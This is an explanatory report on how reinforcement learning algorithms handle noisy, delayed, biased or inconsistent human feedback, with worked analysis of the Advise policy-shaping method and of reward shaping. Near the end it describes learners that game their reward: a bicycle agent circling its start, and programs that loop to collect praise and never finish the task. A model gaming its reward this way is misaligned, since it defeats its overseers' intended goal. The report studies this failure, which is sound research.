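# How well algorithms that learn from people tolerate noisy and variable human feedback

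## How machines learn from human feedback and how the feedback goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. A programmer usually writes the scoring rule in advance, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A formula for "drive considerately" or "answer helpfully" would be about as hard to produce as the behaviour itself. People can still often recognise good behaviour, so some algorithms learn from their feedback instead. A person watches the program and says "right" or "wrong", picks the better of two attempts, or takes over the controls.

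Human feedback is less consistent than a written rule, which returns the same score for the same event every time. People press the wrong key, look away, get tired and disagree with one another. Many of the algorithms come with proofs that learning will succeed, but the proofs assume that people err in particular ways, and real people often don't.

### A column of five cells

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a toy problem small enough to work by hand. Five cells stand in a column, with a dead end at the top and the goal at the bottom. Entering either one ends the run. In the three cells between them, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, the learner can move up or down. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move.

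The learner's *state* is the cell it occupies, its *actions* are up and down, and its *reward* is the payment. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always move down" or "toss a coin". An *episode* is one run from the starting cell to an end cell. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A reward that arrives k moves later is multiplied by γ^k.

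The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and follows a given policy from then on. If the policy from then on is the best possible one, the six Q-values depend only on γ:

| Cell and move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cell 2, up | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Cell 2, down | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
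| Cell 3, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cell 3, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so only the last step before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, a detour does not lower the reward's value, so the two moves in cell 2 tie. The middle setting gives useful guidance in every cell. In cell 2, for example, moving up first delays the reward by two moves and lowers its discounted value from 0.90 to 0.73.

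A program does not start out with this table. *Q-learning*, a standard method for filling it in, begins with a guess (all zeros, say) and adjusts one entry after every move:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received and η a step size between 0 and 1. If all entries start at zero, the first arrival at the goal changes only the entry for "cell 3, down". The next visit to cell 2 can then raise "cell 2, down", and so value spreads back up the column one cell at a time. Human feedback is attractive even where a reward already exists because a person could approve the first good step out of cell 1 as soon as it happens.

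The last term, *advantage*, matters a good deal for interpreting human praise. It measures how much better an action is than the learner's current average behaviour in that situation, and it equals the action's Q-value minus the average Q-value of whatever the policy would do there. In cell 2, with γ = 0.9 and a learner that chooses by coin toss in every cell, moving down is worth 0.60 and moving up 0.15, so the average is 0.38 and the advantage of moving down is about +0.22. For a learner that already moves down every time, the move and the average are both worth 0.90, so the advantage is zero. The move is equally good in both cases, and its advantage differs only because the learner has changed.

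### Three forms of human input

People can teach algorithms in many ways. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses six types, including verbal descriptions and full demonstrations. Three forms matter most for the guarantees and their limits.

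*Evaluative feedback* is a person's judgement of something the learner has just done. In the column, the learner moves up from cell 2 and the person says "wrong". The person can give this feedback without being able to do the task, but it carries little information. "Wrong" identifies the right move when there are only two, but leaves nine candidates when there are ten. Algorithms also differ in how they interpret the judgement. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes algorithms that treat it as a reward, as something like a Q-value, or as an advantage. Policy shaping treats it as evidence about which action is best and combines that evidence directly with the learner's own policy. These interpretations lead to different learning rules, so the same "wrong" can change two learners by different amounts.

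A *preference comparison* is a statement that one of two behaviours or answers is better. The person sees two short clips of the learner at work, or two answers to one question, and chooses. From many such choices the algorithm fits a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would score a behaviour, and then trains the policy to score well on it. Nearly all of this work starts from one formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two behaviours, the probability that a person prefers A is

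P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. Only the gap enters, so adding ten points to every behaviour changes no prediction; as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward and never its absolute level. (In the language-model setting they describe, the prompt takes the place of the state and the whole answer the place of the action. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem with no later moves, so discounting drops out.)

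The formula also implies that people make mistakes mainly on close calls and hardly ever on obvious ones. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of test tasks for learning from comparisons, adjusts this by multiplying the rewards by a "rationality constant" β. At β = 0 the simulated person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices become perfect. *B-Pref* also adds a separate chance of flipping the label by accident, however large the difference in reward. Someone who hits the wrong button one time in ten will sometimes mark a crash as better than a safe arrival. Under the plain formula that choice is almost impossible, so a reward model fitted to that label as if it were a real preference has to distort its scores.

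A *correction* replaces the learner's action with the person's own. Two procedures that recur in the literature, DAgger (dataset aggregation) and its human-gated variant HG-DAgger, use corrections to address a weakness of plain imitation. A program trained only on an expert's good driving has no examples of getting back onto the road, so one small error leads to unfamiliar states and then to larger errors. In DAgger, the learner visits states under its own policy and an expert labels them with the action they would have taken, though that action is usually not carried out. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes the controls whenever they see fit.

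A correction shows the learner a better action, which the label "wrong" does not. The learner can also use the timing of a takeover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models the expert as keeping a running total of the learner's errors over a recent window, perhaps the last thirty moves, and stepping in when the total passes a personal threshold. Under this model, the moves just before a takeover are suspect, and a stretch without one counts as mild approval. The strength of that approval depends on the threshold, which varies with the expert's attention.

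### Seven ways feedback departs from the ideal

An ideal teacher would judge every action immediately, correctly and by the same standard. Real feedback falls short of this in at least seven ways.

The simplest error is a random slip, such as hitting the button beside "like" by mistake. For right/wrong feedback, the *consistency* C is the probability that the feedback agrees with the truth. A perfect teacher has C = 1, and one who answers at random has C = 0.5. For comparisons, the usual measure is the *flip rate* ε, the probability that a label is reversed.

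People sometimes give no feedback, and the learner may not be able to tell whether their silence means approval or indifference. The *feedback likelihood* L is the probability that the person responds at all after an action. If the silences are random, a low L only slows learning, but often they aren't random. Some teachers speak only to praise, so their silence means "wrong", while others speak only to scold, so their silence means "right". Simulations also differ in how they treat silence. Lee and colleagues let a simulated teacher skip a comparison when both clips are poor, which makes the skip informative. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts their list of faults to single clips with right/wrong labels and replaces the skips with labels missing at random.

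Delayed feedback does harm by attaching a correct judgement to the wrong action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) allow for a reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so praise arrives six to twenty-four decisions late. With corrections the lag can be much longer, because the person may wait to see whether the learner recovers. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path while the expert intervenes only just before it hits a tree. The correction teaches the robot to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. *GAINS* (2026), a method for learning from takeovers, starts from the observation that reaction times vary and judgement is subjective, so people take over early on one occasion and late on another in similar situations.

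People's standards also change over time. A grader judges the sixtieth essay of the evening differently from the first. Metz and colleagues list fatigue, the order in which items appear and the person's own learning among the causes. Corrections also change as trust grows, since an expert who has watched a system drive competently for an hour stops staying ready to take the controls.

Feedback may also depend on how well the learner is doing. A parent applauds a toddler's three wobbling steps but not the same steps from a six-year-old. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent. They argue that it is good teaching, because praise that fades once a habit has formed saves the teacher effort, and praise for an imperfect improvement shows a beginner which way to go. The advantage of moving down in cell 2 follows the same pattern, at +0.22 for the coin-tosser and zero for the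 expert. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action will wrongly lower its estimate of the action when the praise fades.

Systematic error recurs in the same situations. A proofreader who believes that "data" can never take a singular verb will strike out the same correct phrase on every page. Metz and colleagues mention a bias towards long or expert-sounding answers and a tendency to give more praise than blame. Lee and colleagues include short-sightedness, in which a person judging a clip mostly remembers how it ended. They model it by giving events less weight the further they are from the end. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an event ten steps before the end keeps about a third of its weight.

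Lastly, people disagree. After the same taxi ride, one passenger may complain that the driver went too slowly and another that she went too fast, without either being mistaken. How often judges disagree varies by task and has to be measured, but where disagreement reflects taste, there may be no single truth for C or ε to refer to. A learner that pools everyone's labels then learns a blend of tastes that possibly nobody holds.

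### Why some errors cancel and others do not

*Random error* affects each label independently and so averages out over many labels, while *systematic error* recurs in the same situations and does not average out. Suppose each label independently has a 0.7 probability of being right and the learner follows the majority. With three labels, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which is 78% of the time. With eleven labels it is right about 92% of the time, and adding more labels brings this closer to 100%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785, with juries in mind. It holds when each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent.

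If all the judges make the same mistakes, adding more votes doesn't improve accuracy. When one judge is right 70% of the time, eleven judges who always give the same answer as that judge are also right 70% of the time.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. For example, four questions in five might be plain, with each label having a 0.8 probability of being right, while the fifth is deceptive, with a probability of only 0.3. Average accuracy is still 0.7, so checking it would not distinguish these judges from the earlier group. A majority of three now gets 76% of questions right, and a majority of eleven gets 81%. With unlimited votes, the figure settles at 80%, because the majority is right on all the plain questions and wrong on all the deceptive ones.

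Judges who work separately are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, each of which can mislead them all. For example, two labellers on different continents may make the same mistake because they work from the same ambiguous instruction sheet. The same is true when one teacher judges one action many times. Repetition corrects for accidental slips, but not for a teacher's sincere belief that up is the right move in cell 2.

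Random error is also easier to detect than systematic error. Metz and colleagues call low random variation *precision* and the absence of systematic error *unbiasedness*. Researchers can estimate precision by asking the same person the same question more than once and counting how often the answer changes. This test doesn't detect bias, because a biased person can answer consistently. Detecting bias requires a set of cases whose right answers are known from another source, and human feedback tends to be needed where no such set exists.

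### What a proof of learning is worth to someone with ten minutes

A *convergence guarantee* is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the learner will end at a given kind of policy after enough data. In Q-learning, the table of Q-values approaches the correct one if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. This guarantee rules out some failures, such as cycling forever or settling on a bad policy, but it doesn't specify how long learning will take. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) raises the practical objection that a learner that quickly reaches 99% of the best performance may be more useful than one that is guaranteed to reach the best performance eventually but learns slowly at first.

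A *performance bound* is a proven limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one after a given amount of data. The standard example, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as a reference point, is a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H moves. To come within ε of the best achievable total reward (this ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the flip rate), a learner needs a number of episodes proportional to S × A × H³ / ε², ignoring slowly growing factors. Halving ε therefore requires four times as many episodes, and doubling the length of an episode requires eight times as many.

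Such bounds hold only with a stated probability, and raising that probability loosens them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives one from the learner's average shortfall during training. If that average is small, a policy picked at random from those the learner used is unlikely to fall far short. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes make it ten times tighter. Under this particular argument, cutting the chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred makes the bound ten times looser.

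A person who gives one judgement every three seconds gives 200 in ten minutes. In the column of five cells, which has six combinations of cell and move, that is about 33 judgements per combination, which is plenty even at C = 0.7. A grid of 20 by 20 cells with four moves has 1,600 combinations, so 200 judgements is only one for every eight combinations. Collecting eleven judgements on each, enough for the majority to be right 92% of the time, would take nearly fifteen hours of continuous work. Learners that generalise from one cell to its neighbours need far fewer judgements, but a mistaken judgement then affects the neighbours too. A theorem about learning from unlimited feedback still holds for this learner, but it is almost no help in predicting the learner's state after ten minutes.

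### Robustness

*Robustness* here means how well a learner's performance holds up as feedback gets worse, not how well it performs with good feedback. It covers both how slowly performance falls and whether it ever falls below what the learner would have reached with no feedback.

Research on algorithms that use predictions draws a close parallel. There a program receives advice from a machine-learning model, and the advice may be wrong. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) calls a program robust if, ideally, it does no worse than standard methods that ignore predictions altogether, however bad the advice. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) keeps that meaning and gives the other part its own name, smoothness: performance should degrade gracefully as the error grows. The separation is useful because a method can have the floor without the slope. Some algorithms in that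 field are brittle, in that an arbitrarily small error in the advice can drop the guarantee from its best level straight to its worst. (The same literature uses "consistency" for performance when the advice is perfect, which has nothing to do with the C of a human teacher.)

Methods that tolerate bad feedback usually gain less from good feedback. A learner that relies completely on its teacher's feedback gains the most from a good teacher and loses the most with a bad one. Suppose a learner scores 60 without feedback. With one method of using feedback, it scores 95 with a careful teacher and 40 with a careless one. With another, it scores 85 and 65. The second method is more robust, but anyone who tests only with careful teachers will choose the first.

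A no-feedback baseline makes sense only where the learner has another source of information. In the column, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 whether or not a person gives feedback. A system that learns its entire reward from comparisons has nothing to aim at without them. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the score a learner reaches from comparisons by the score it would reach with the true reward, and they repeat the measurement with simulated teachers that each have a single fault. This shows how much each fault lowers the score, but only a comparison with the unaided learner can show whether the feedback was worth the person's time.

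## What policy shaping guarantees and what it assumes

The Advise algorithm introduced policy shaping as an alternative to the common practice of turning praise into extra reward (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, *Policy Shaping*, 2013). It uses a person's "right" and "wrong" labels to steer the learner's choices without changing the reward.

Policy shaping assumes that the person knows the right answer and that errors creep in between what they mean and what the learner receives, as when a finger slips. It also assumes that the person's consistency, C, and feedback likelihood, L, are the same in every state.

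(Some papers use the phrase "policy shaping" for something else. MacGlashan and colleagues use it for a teaching strategy in which the person praises an imperfect improvement and then criticises the same behaviour once the learner can do better.)

### From labels to a probability

Suppose the learner has moved down from cell 2 several times, and the person has said "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If down is a good move, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the chance of seeing these labels is proportional to C^u × (1−C)^v. If down is a bad move, the two swap places and the chance is proportional to C^v × (1−C)^u. Bayes' rule weighs one explanation against the other. If both were equally likely before any feedback,

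P(good) = C^u (1−C)^v / [ C^u (1−C)^v + C^v (1−C)^u ]

Dividing top and bottom by C^v (1−C)^v leaves only the difference between the counts, Δ = u − v:

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Equivalently, each net "right" multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), which is 4 here, so two of them move the odds from 1:1 to 16:1. At C = 0.55 the multiplier is only 1.22, and two net "right" labels give 60%. At C = 0.5 it is 1, and feedback has no effect. Below 0.5 it is less than 1, so the learner counts "right" as evidence against the action. A teacher with C = 0.2 is therefore as useful as one with C = 0.8 once the learner knows which teacher it has, as Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*.

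Since only the difference matters, two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones have the same effect as twelve "right" and ten "wrong". That is correct if C really is 0.8. But a teacher with C = 0.8 should give the correct label about 18 times in 22, so a split of twelve to ten strongly suggests that C is lower for this action. Advise takes C as given, so it can't use this evidence.

### One best action per state

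The formula above judges each action on its own labels. Advise itself uses a second version, which assumes that exactly one action in each state is best and that the person has that action in mind. A "right" for one action then counts against all the others, so each label carries more information. The probability that action a is the best one is proportional to

C^Δ(a) × (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

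The first factor is the evidence that a is good and the second is the evidence that the others are bad. Dividing every action's score by the same quantity, (1−C) raised to the sum of Δ over all the actions, gives an equivalent and simpler form:

π_F(a) ∝ (C / (1−C))^Δ(a)

Here π_F is the *feedback policy*, and ∝ means that the program rescales the scores to add up to 1. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) use this form in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If a state has four actions, with C = 0.8, Δ = 2 for one action and no labels on the rest, the scores are 16, 1, 1 and 1, so the approved action gets a probability of 84%. This is lower than 94% because the action started at one chance in four rather than one in two.

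A referee for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where *Policy Shaping* appeared, objected in a published review that the second formula contradicts the first, which treats the labels on other actions as irrelevant. The two formulas do rest on different assumptions, and the choice between them matters. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), which tested the method with people, multiplied the learner's own policy by the first formula and then rescaled. In the four-action example, the feedback scores are then 0.94, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the approved action 39%. Even unlimited praise would raise this only to 40%, because each unlabelled action keeps its score of 0.5. Under this variant, feedback can single out one action only if the person also labels the others "wrong".

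### Combining feedback with the learner's own experience

The learner meanwhile forms its own view from rewards. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a spread of plausible values for each Q-value in place of a single number. The program draws one value per action from these spreads, notes which action came out highest, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that an action wins is its probability under the learner's own policy, π_R. Advise then multiplies:

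π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose the learner's early experience in cell 2 favours moving up, 70% to 30%, while the feedback favours moving down, 94% to 6%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each move gives about 0.04 for up and 0.28 for down, so the combined policy moves down 87% of the time. If the person had given no feedback, π_F would be 50:50 and the learner would follow its own experience.

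*Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note for astronomers who classify stars and quasars, shows when multiplying is justified. The two bodies of data must be independent once the true answer is fixed, and the product must be divided by the starting probability that both sources share. When every action starts out equally likely, that division has no effect after rescaling. The version with one best action therefore meets the second condition, but whether it meets the first depends on the teacher.

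### The convergence claim

Griffith and colleagues claim that, given sufficient time, with L above 0 and C not equal to 0.5, the information received from the person "should be enough" for the agent to choose the optimal policy with probability 1. They add that the agent may well reach its own optimal policy sooner through rewards. They make the claim in part of one paragraph, without stating it as a theorem or giving a convergence rate, and they left it out of a shorter version of the paper.

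Under the paper's model of the teacher, the claim about feedback is sound, and the reason is the law of large numbers. It helps to work with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds means adding log-odds. Each label on a good action adds ln(C/(1−C)) with probability C and subtracts it with probability 1 − C. The average change per label is

(2C − 1) × ln( C / (1−C) )

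This is positive for every C except 0.5, including values below 0.5, where both factors are negative. A sum of independent steps with a positive average grows without limit, so the probability that the action is good approaches 1.

The argument requires the learner to keep returning to every state, because a positive L supplies labels only where the learner goes. The claim omits this condition. A learner that starts each run in cell 3 and always moves down never collects a label on cell 1. This does no harm in the column, but in a larger task an early mistake could keep the learner away from the region containing the best route.

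### How many labels it takes

The missing rate follows from the same formula, though the figures here are this report's calculation, not the paper's. Being 99% sure means odds of 99:1, or log-odds of 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by the average gain per label gives the typical number of labels an action needs, and dividing that by L gives the number of visits.

| C | Average gain per label | Labels for 99% | Visits at L = 0.5 | Visits at L = 0.1 |
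|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 14 | 28 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 57 | 114 | 570 |
| 0.55 | 0.020 | 229 | 458 | 2,290 |

These numbers are for the first formula, where an action starts at even odds. An action that starts as one of four needs about seven labels at C = 0.8 if no other action receives any.

When C, the probability that a label is correct, is close to 0.5, halving its distance from 0.5 quadruples the number of labels needed. A teacher accurate enough to need only six labels for each combination of cell and move on the 20 by 20 grid would take eight hours at one label every three seconds. A teacher with C = 0.55 would take about 305 hours, though the convergence claim applies equally to both.

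These are averages, and individual runs vary a good deal. After six labels at C = 0.8, a good action has reached 99% in about two cases out of three. In a quarter of cases it stands at 94%, and in the remaining tenth at 50% or below. Someone who wants a guarantee needs more labels. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove a bound for the same log-odds rule, applied to a panel of independent experts of known competence who vote on a yes-or-no question. With n voters who all have competence C, the chance that the rule picks the wrong answer is at most

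exp( −½ × n × (C − ½) × ln(C/(1−C)) )

Under the bound, getting this below 1% takes 23 labels at C = 0.8 and 918 at C = 0.55, about four times the averages in the table. The bound is somewhat loose, because summing the exact probabilities shows that 13 labels are enough at C = 0.8 and roughly 540 at C = 0.55.

### When C is wrong, or differs between states

Advise needs an estimate, Ĉ, of C before the first label arrives. Each label then changes the log-odds by an average of (2C − 1) × ln(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)), because the true C determines how often the labels are right and Ĉ determines how much each one counts. As long as C and Ĉ are on the same side of 0.5, the log-odds still move in the right direction in the long run, so the convergence claim holds despite a moderate error in Ĉ.

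A wrong estimate of C distorts the learner's confidence during learning. Two net "right" labels from a teacher with C = 0.6 justify 69% confidence. With Ĉ = 0.9, the learner treats them as 99%, which is enough to override a good deal of its own correct experience. An estimate that is too low wastes feedback. Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate, based on tests in two small games, while the shorter version of their paper recommends getting as close to the true value as possible. The derivation supports only the second recommendation, since the probabilities are correct only when Ĉ equals C. Several later papers, including *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019), list the need to know C as one of Advise's main limitations and estimate it during learning.

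Using a single number for C is a more serious problem, because a teacher may not be equally reliable in every state. A teacher with the same mix as the judges of plain and deceptive questions would be right 80% of the time in four states out of five and 30% in the fifth. If the learner has measured the average perfectly, Ĉ = 0.7. In the fifth state the average change per label is then (2 × 0.3 − 1) × ln(0.7/0.3), or −0.34, so each label there makes the learner, on average, more confident in the wrong action. After about 14 labels on the right action, the learner is typically 99% sure that it is bad, and after 30 the odds against it are about 26,000 to 1. A higher Ĉ speeds this up, and at Ĉ = 0.8 the learner reaches 99% after about eight labels.

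The learner's own rewards count as evidence against the feedback, so the outcome depends on which evidence grows faster. If rewards in that state are rare or noisy, the feedback can outweigh them for a very long time. Yamagata and colleagues estimate one C per teacher and leave trainers who are unreliable only in certain situations to future work.

C can also change as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people tended to praise a step when the learner had behaved badly before it and to criticise the same step when the learner had behaved better. One of the NIPS referees raised the same concern with an example from animal training. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback guides the learner's exploration, and that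 the values learned from rewards take over once the feedback subsides. This works if the trainer stops giving feedback, because Δ then stays fixed while the evidence from rewards keeps growing. The reply is less convincing if the trainer keeps giving labels that depend on the learner's progress.

### When errors repeat

The formulas multiply the probabilities of the labels, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is an approximation, since a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again.

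Advise treats repeated labels as independent, which can greatly inflate its odds. Suppose a teacher forms one opinion about each action, is right about 80% of them, and repeats that opinion every time. Ten "right" labels contain no more information than the first, so the correct odds are 4:1. Advise multiplies by 4 ten times and gets odds of about a million to one, in favor of a false conclusion for one action in five. Berend and Kontorovich also need independence for their theorem, and call it their only truly restrictive assumption.

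Griffith and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the person knows the right answer and only the channel is noisy. That assumption fits slips of the finger reasonably well but not mistaken beliefs, and a real teacher's C reflects both kinds of error.

### Good moves, and labels that arrive late

Policy shaping assumes that each state has only one optimal action, but some states have two that are equally good. The simulated teacher could recognise only one, so the researchers made the assumption true in their games by taking ten points off the reward for any other optimal action. A referee thought the assumption too strong. The researchers replied that if a person approves several actions, all of them will still come to rank above the bad ones, but more slowly.

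If down and up are equally good and the person approves both 80% of the time, their counts are equal on average, but chance drives them apart. After 50 labels on each, a typical gap is eight, and at C = 0.8 a gap of eight means odds of 65,000 to 1. The learner arbitrarily commits to one of the two almost completely, but loses nothing because they are equally good.

Policy shaping has trouble when people say "right" to any move that seems reasonable. If the best move and a merely adequate one both earn approval 80% of the time, the same arithmetic applies to both, and chance decides which one the feedback favours. The teacher's C is 0.8 for judging whether a move is reasonable, but only 0.2 for judging whether the adequate move is the best one. More feedback will rule out the poor moves but won't identify the optimal policy.

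Advise also assigns every label to the action the learner has just taken. Griffith and colleagues leave matching late labels to the right actions for future work. If half the labels land on some other action, where they are right or wrong by chance, the effective C falls from 0.8 to 0.65, and the typical number of labels needed for 99% confidence rises from 6 to 25. One referee suggested that delay might explain much of the inconsistency in human feedback, and saw this as a reason to favour a method that allows for inconsistency. That argument holds if the misplaced labels fall at random. But if praise for dodging a ghost regularly lands on the next move, that move is wrongly approved every time, and the error no longer averages out.

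### The learner's estimate of its own uncertainty

Another referee complained that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already account for reliability: if C is near 0.5, π_F is nearly flat and barely changes the product. That is correct provided π_R also reflects the learner's uncertainty accurately. They acknowledge that Bayesian Q-learning only approximates this uncertainty and reduces it too quickly. They compensated with a hand-tuned exploration setting, which was 0.5 in one game and 0.0001 in the other.

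Overconfidence is especially harmful when probabilities are multiplied. If an action wins none of the random draws, its estimated probability is zero, and the product stays zero however much praise the action receives. Unless the program keeps every probability above some small minimum, early bad luck could rule out the best action while the person is still approving it.

Independence can also fail here because the person and the learner watch the same events. When the game ends badly by chance, the learner's Q-value drops and the person may also say "wrong", in which case the product counts the same bad luck twice.

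### The case for the approach

Anyone using a method that converts praise into reward has to choose how much reward a "right" adds. Griffith and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 for the methods they compared with Advise, and for one of them the best value was 100 in one game and 1 in the other. Those methods also needed settings for how quickly the influence of feedback grows and fades, and suitable values depended on the size of the task. Advise replaces all these settings with Ĉ, which has a plain meaning and depends only on the teacher. Someone could estimate it by checking a sample of labels against known answers.

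Cederborg and colleagues also argue that people can judge whether the last move was good much more easily than they can give feedback that works as a reward. Rewards have to add up correctly over a whole sequence, so a teacher would have to make the penalty for creating a problem outweigh all the praise for cleaning it up afterwards. Policy shaping keeps feedback out of the reward, a separation that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to classify such methods. The learner's Q-values therefore come only from the task's own rewards, so if a misguided teacher stops giving feedback, later experience can outweigh the old labels.

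One referee doubted that Advise avoids converting feedback into a value, since Δ is a number computed from praise. Its developers replied that Δ never enters the learner's reward calculations. That holds for Bayesian Q-learning, but less well for a common simplification. Many learners, including the one Cederborg and colleagues used, choose actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a "temperature" that sets how much the learner explores. Multiplying e^(Q/T) by (C/(1−C))^Δ has the same effect as adding T × ln(C/(1−C)) to the action's Q-value for every net "right". With their temperature of 1.5 and C = 0.8, each label is worth about 2 points, in a game where a food pellet is worth 10. Praise is therefore still converted into reward, at a rate that depends on a hand-tuned exploration setting. The e^(Q/T) rule also ignores how often the learner has tried an action, so the same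 Q-values produce the same confidence after one visit as after a thousand.

The referees were favourable overall, and one called the paper excellent. They still had doubts about the easy test games, the modest theoretical advance and the amount of feedback required. One referee argued that the gains didn't justify so much feedback, and that the same knowledge, given as demonstrations, would let the learner start from a good policy. Griffith and colleagues replied that people can often criticise a move even when they couldn't give a complete and optimal demonstration, and that a program can turn any demonstration into "right" labels that Advise can use.

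## Convergence proofs for feedback read as reward or advantage

Advise keeps a person's labels separate from the task's reward. A simpler method is to turn each "right" label into a bonus, add it to the reward, and maximise the total with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. Q-learning's convergence guarantee still applies, but the algorithm now converges to the best policy for reward and bonuses combined, which may be a bad policy for the task.

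### Which bonuses are harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Write F(s, s′) for the bonus on moving from state s to state s′. The bonus is safe if there is a function Φ, which gives each state a number called its *potential*, such that for every move

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any bonus that doesn't fit this form will change the best policy in at least some tasks.

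In the proof, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. The learner gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. If end states have a potential of zero, the bonuses over a whole run add up to −Φ(start), whatever the learner does in between. Every Q-value in a state therefore falls by the same amount, so the ranking of actions does not change. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, that this is true of every policy. A nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

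Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### A loop of praise

Ordinary praise can produce the same behaviour in the column of five cells. Suppose a person gives +1 for every step down and nothing for a step up. From cell 3, entering the goal brings a reward of 1 and praise of 1, and the episode ends. The learner could instead move up to cell 2, back down to cell 3, and so on forever, collecting praise on every second move. That is worth

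γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, circling earns 4.74 and finishing earns 2. Circling earns more for any γ above about 0.78. To prevent it, the person would have to give the last step praise of more than 3.74 at γ = 0.9, and more than 48 at γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, the theorem requires the bonuses around any loop to add up to zero, but here they add up to 1. They would add up to zero if the person scolded each step up as strongly as they praised each step down.

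Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill, and found that 45 had given more praise than punishment. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their programs could not clear ten lines a game. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the feedback of each of the 19 car trainers and trained new learners on it. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, a car that never reached the top, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The failing learners generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones.

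Those 19 people had been teaching a learner with γ = 0, so they might have behaved differently with a more far-sighted one. In a second experiment, people taught learners with various values of γ to cross a small maze. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with net praise. Even among the people who mostly punished, half created such a loop.

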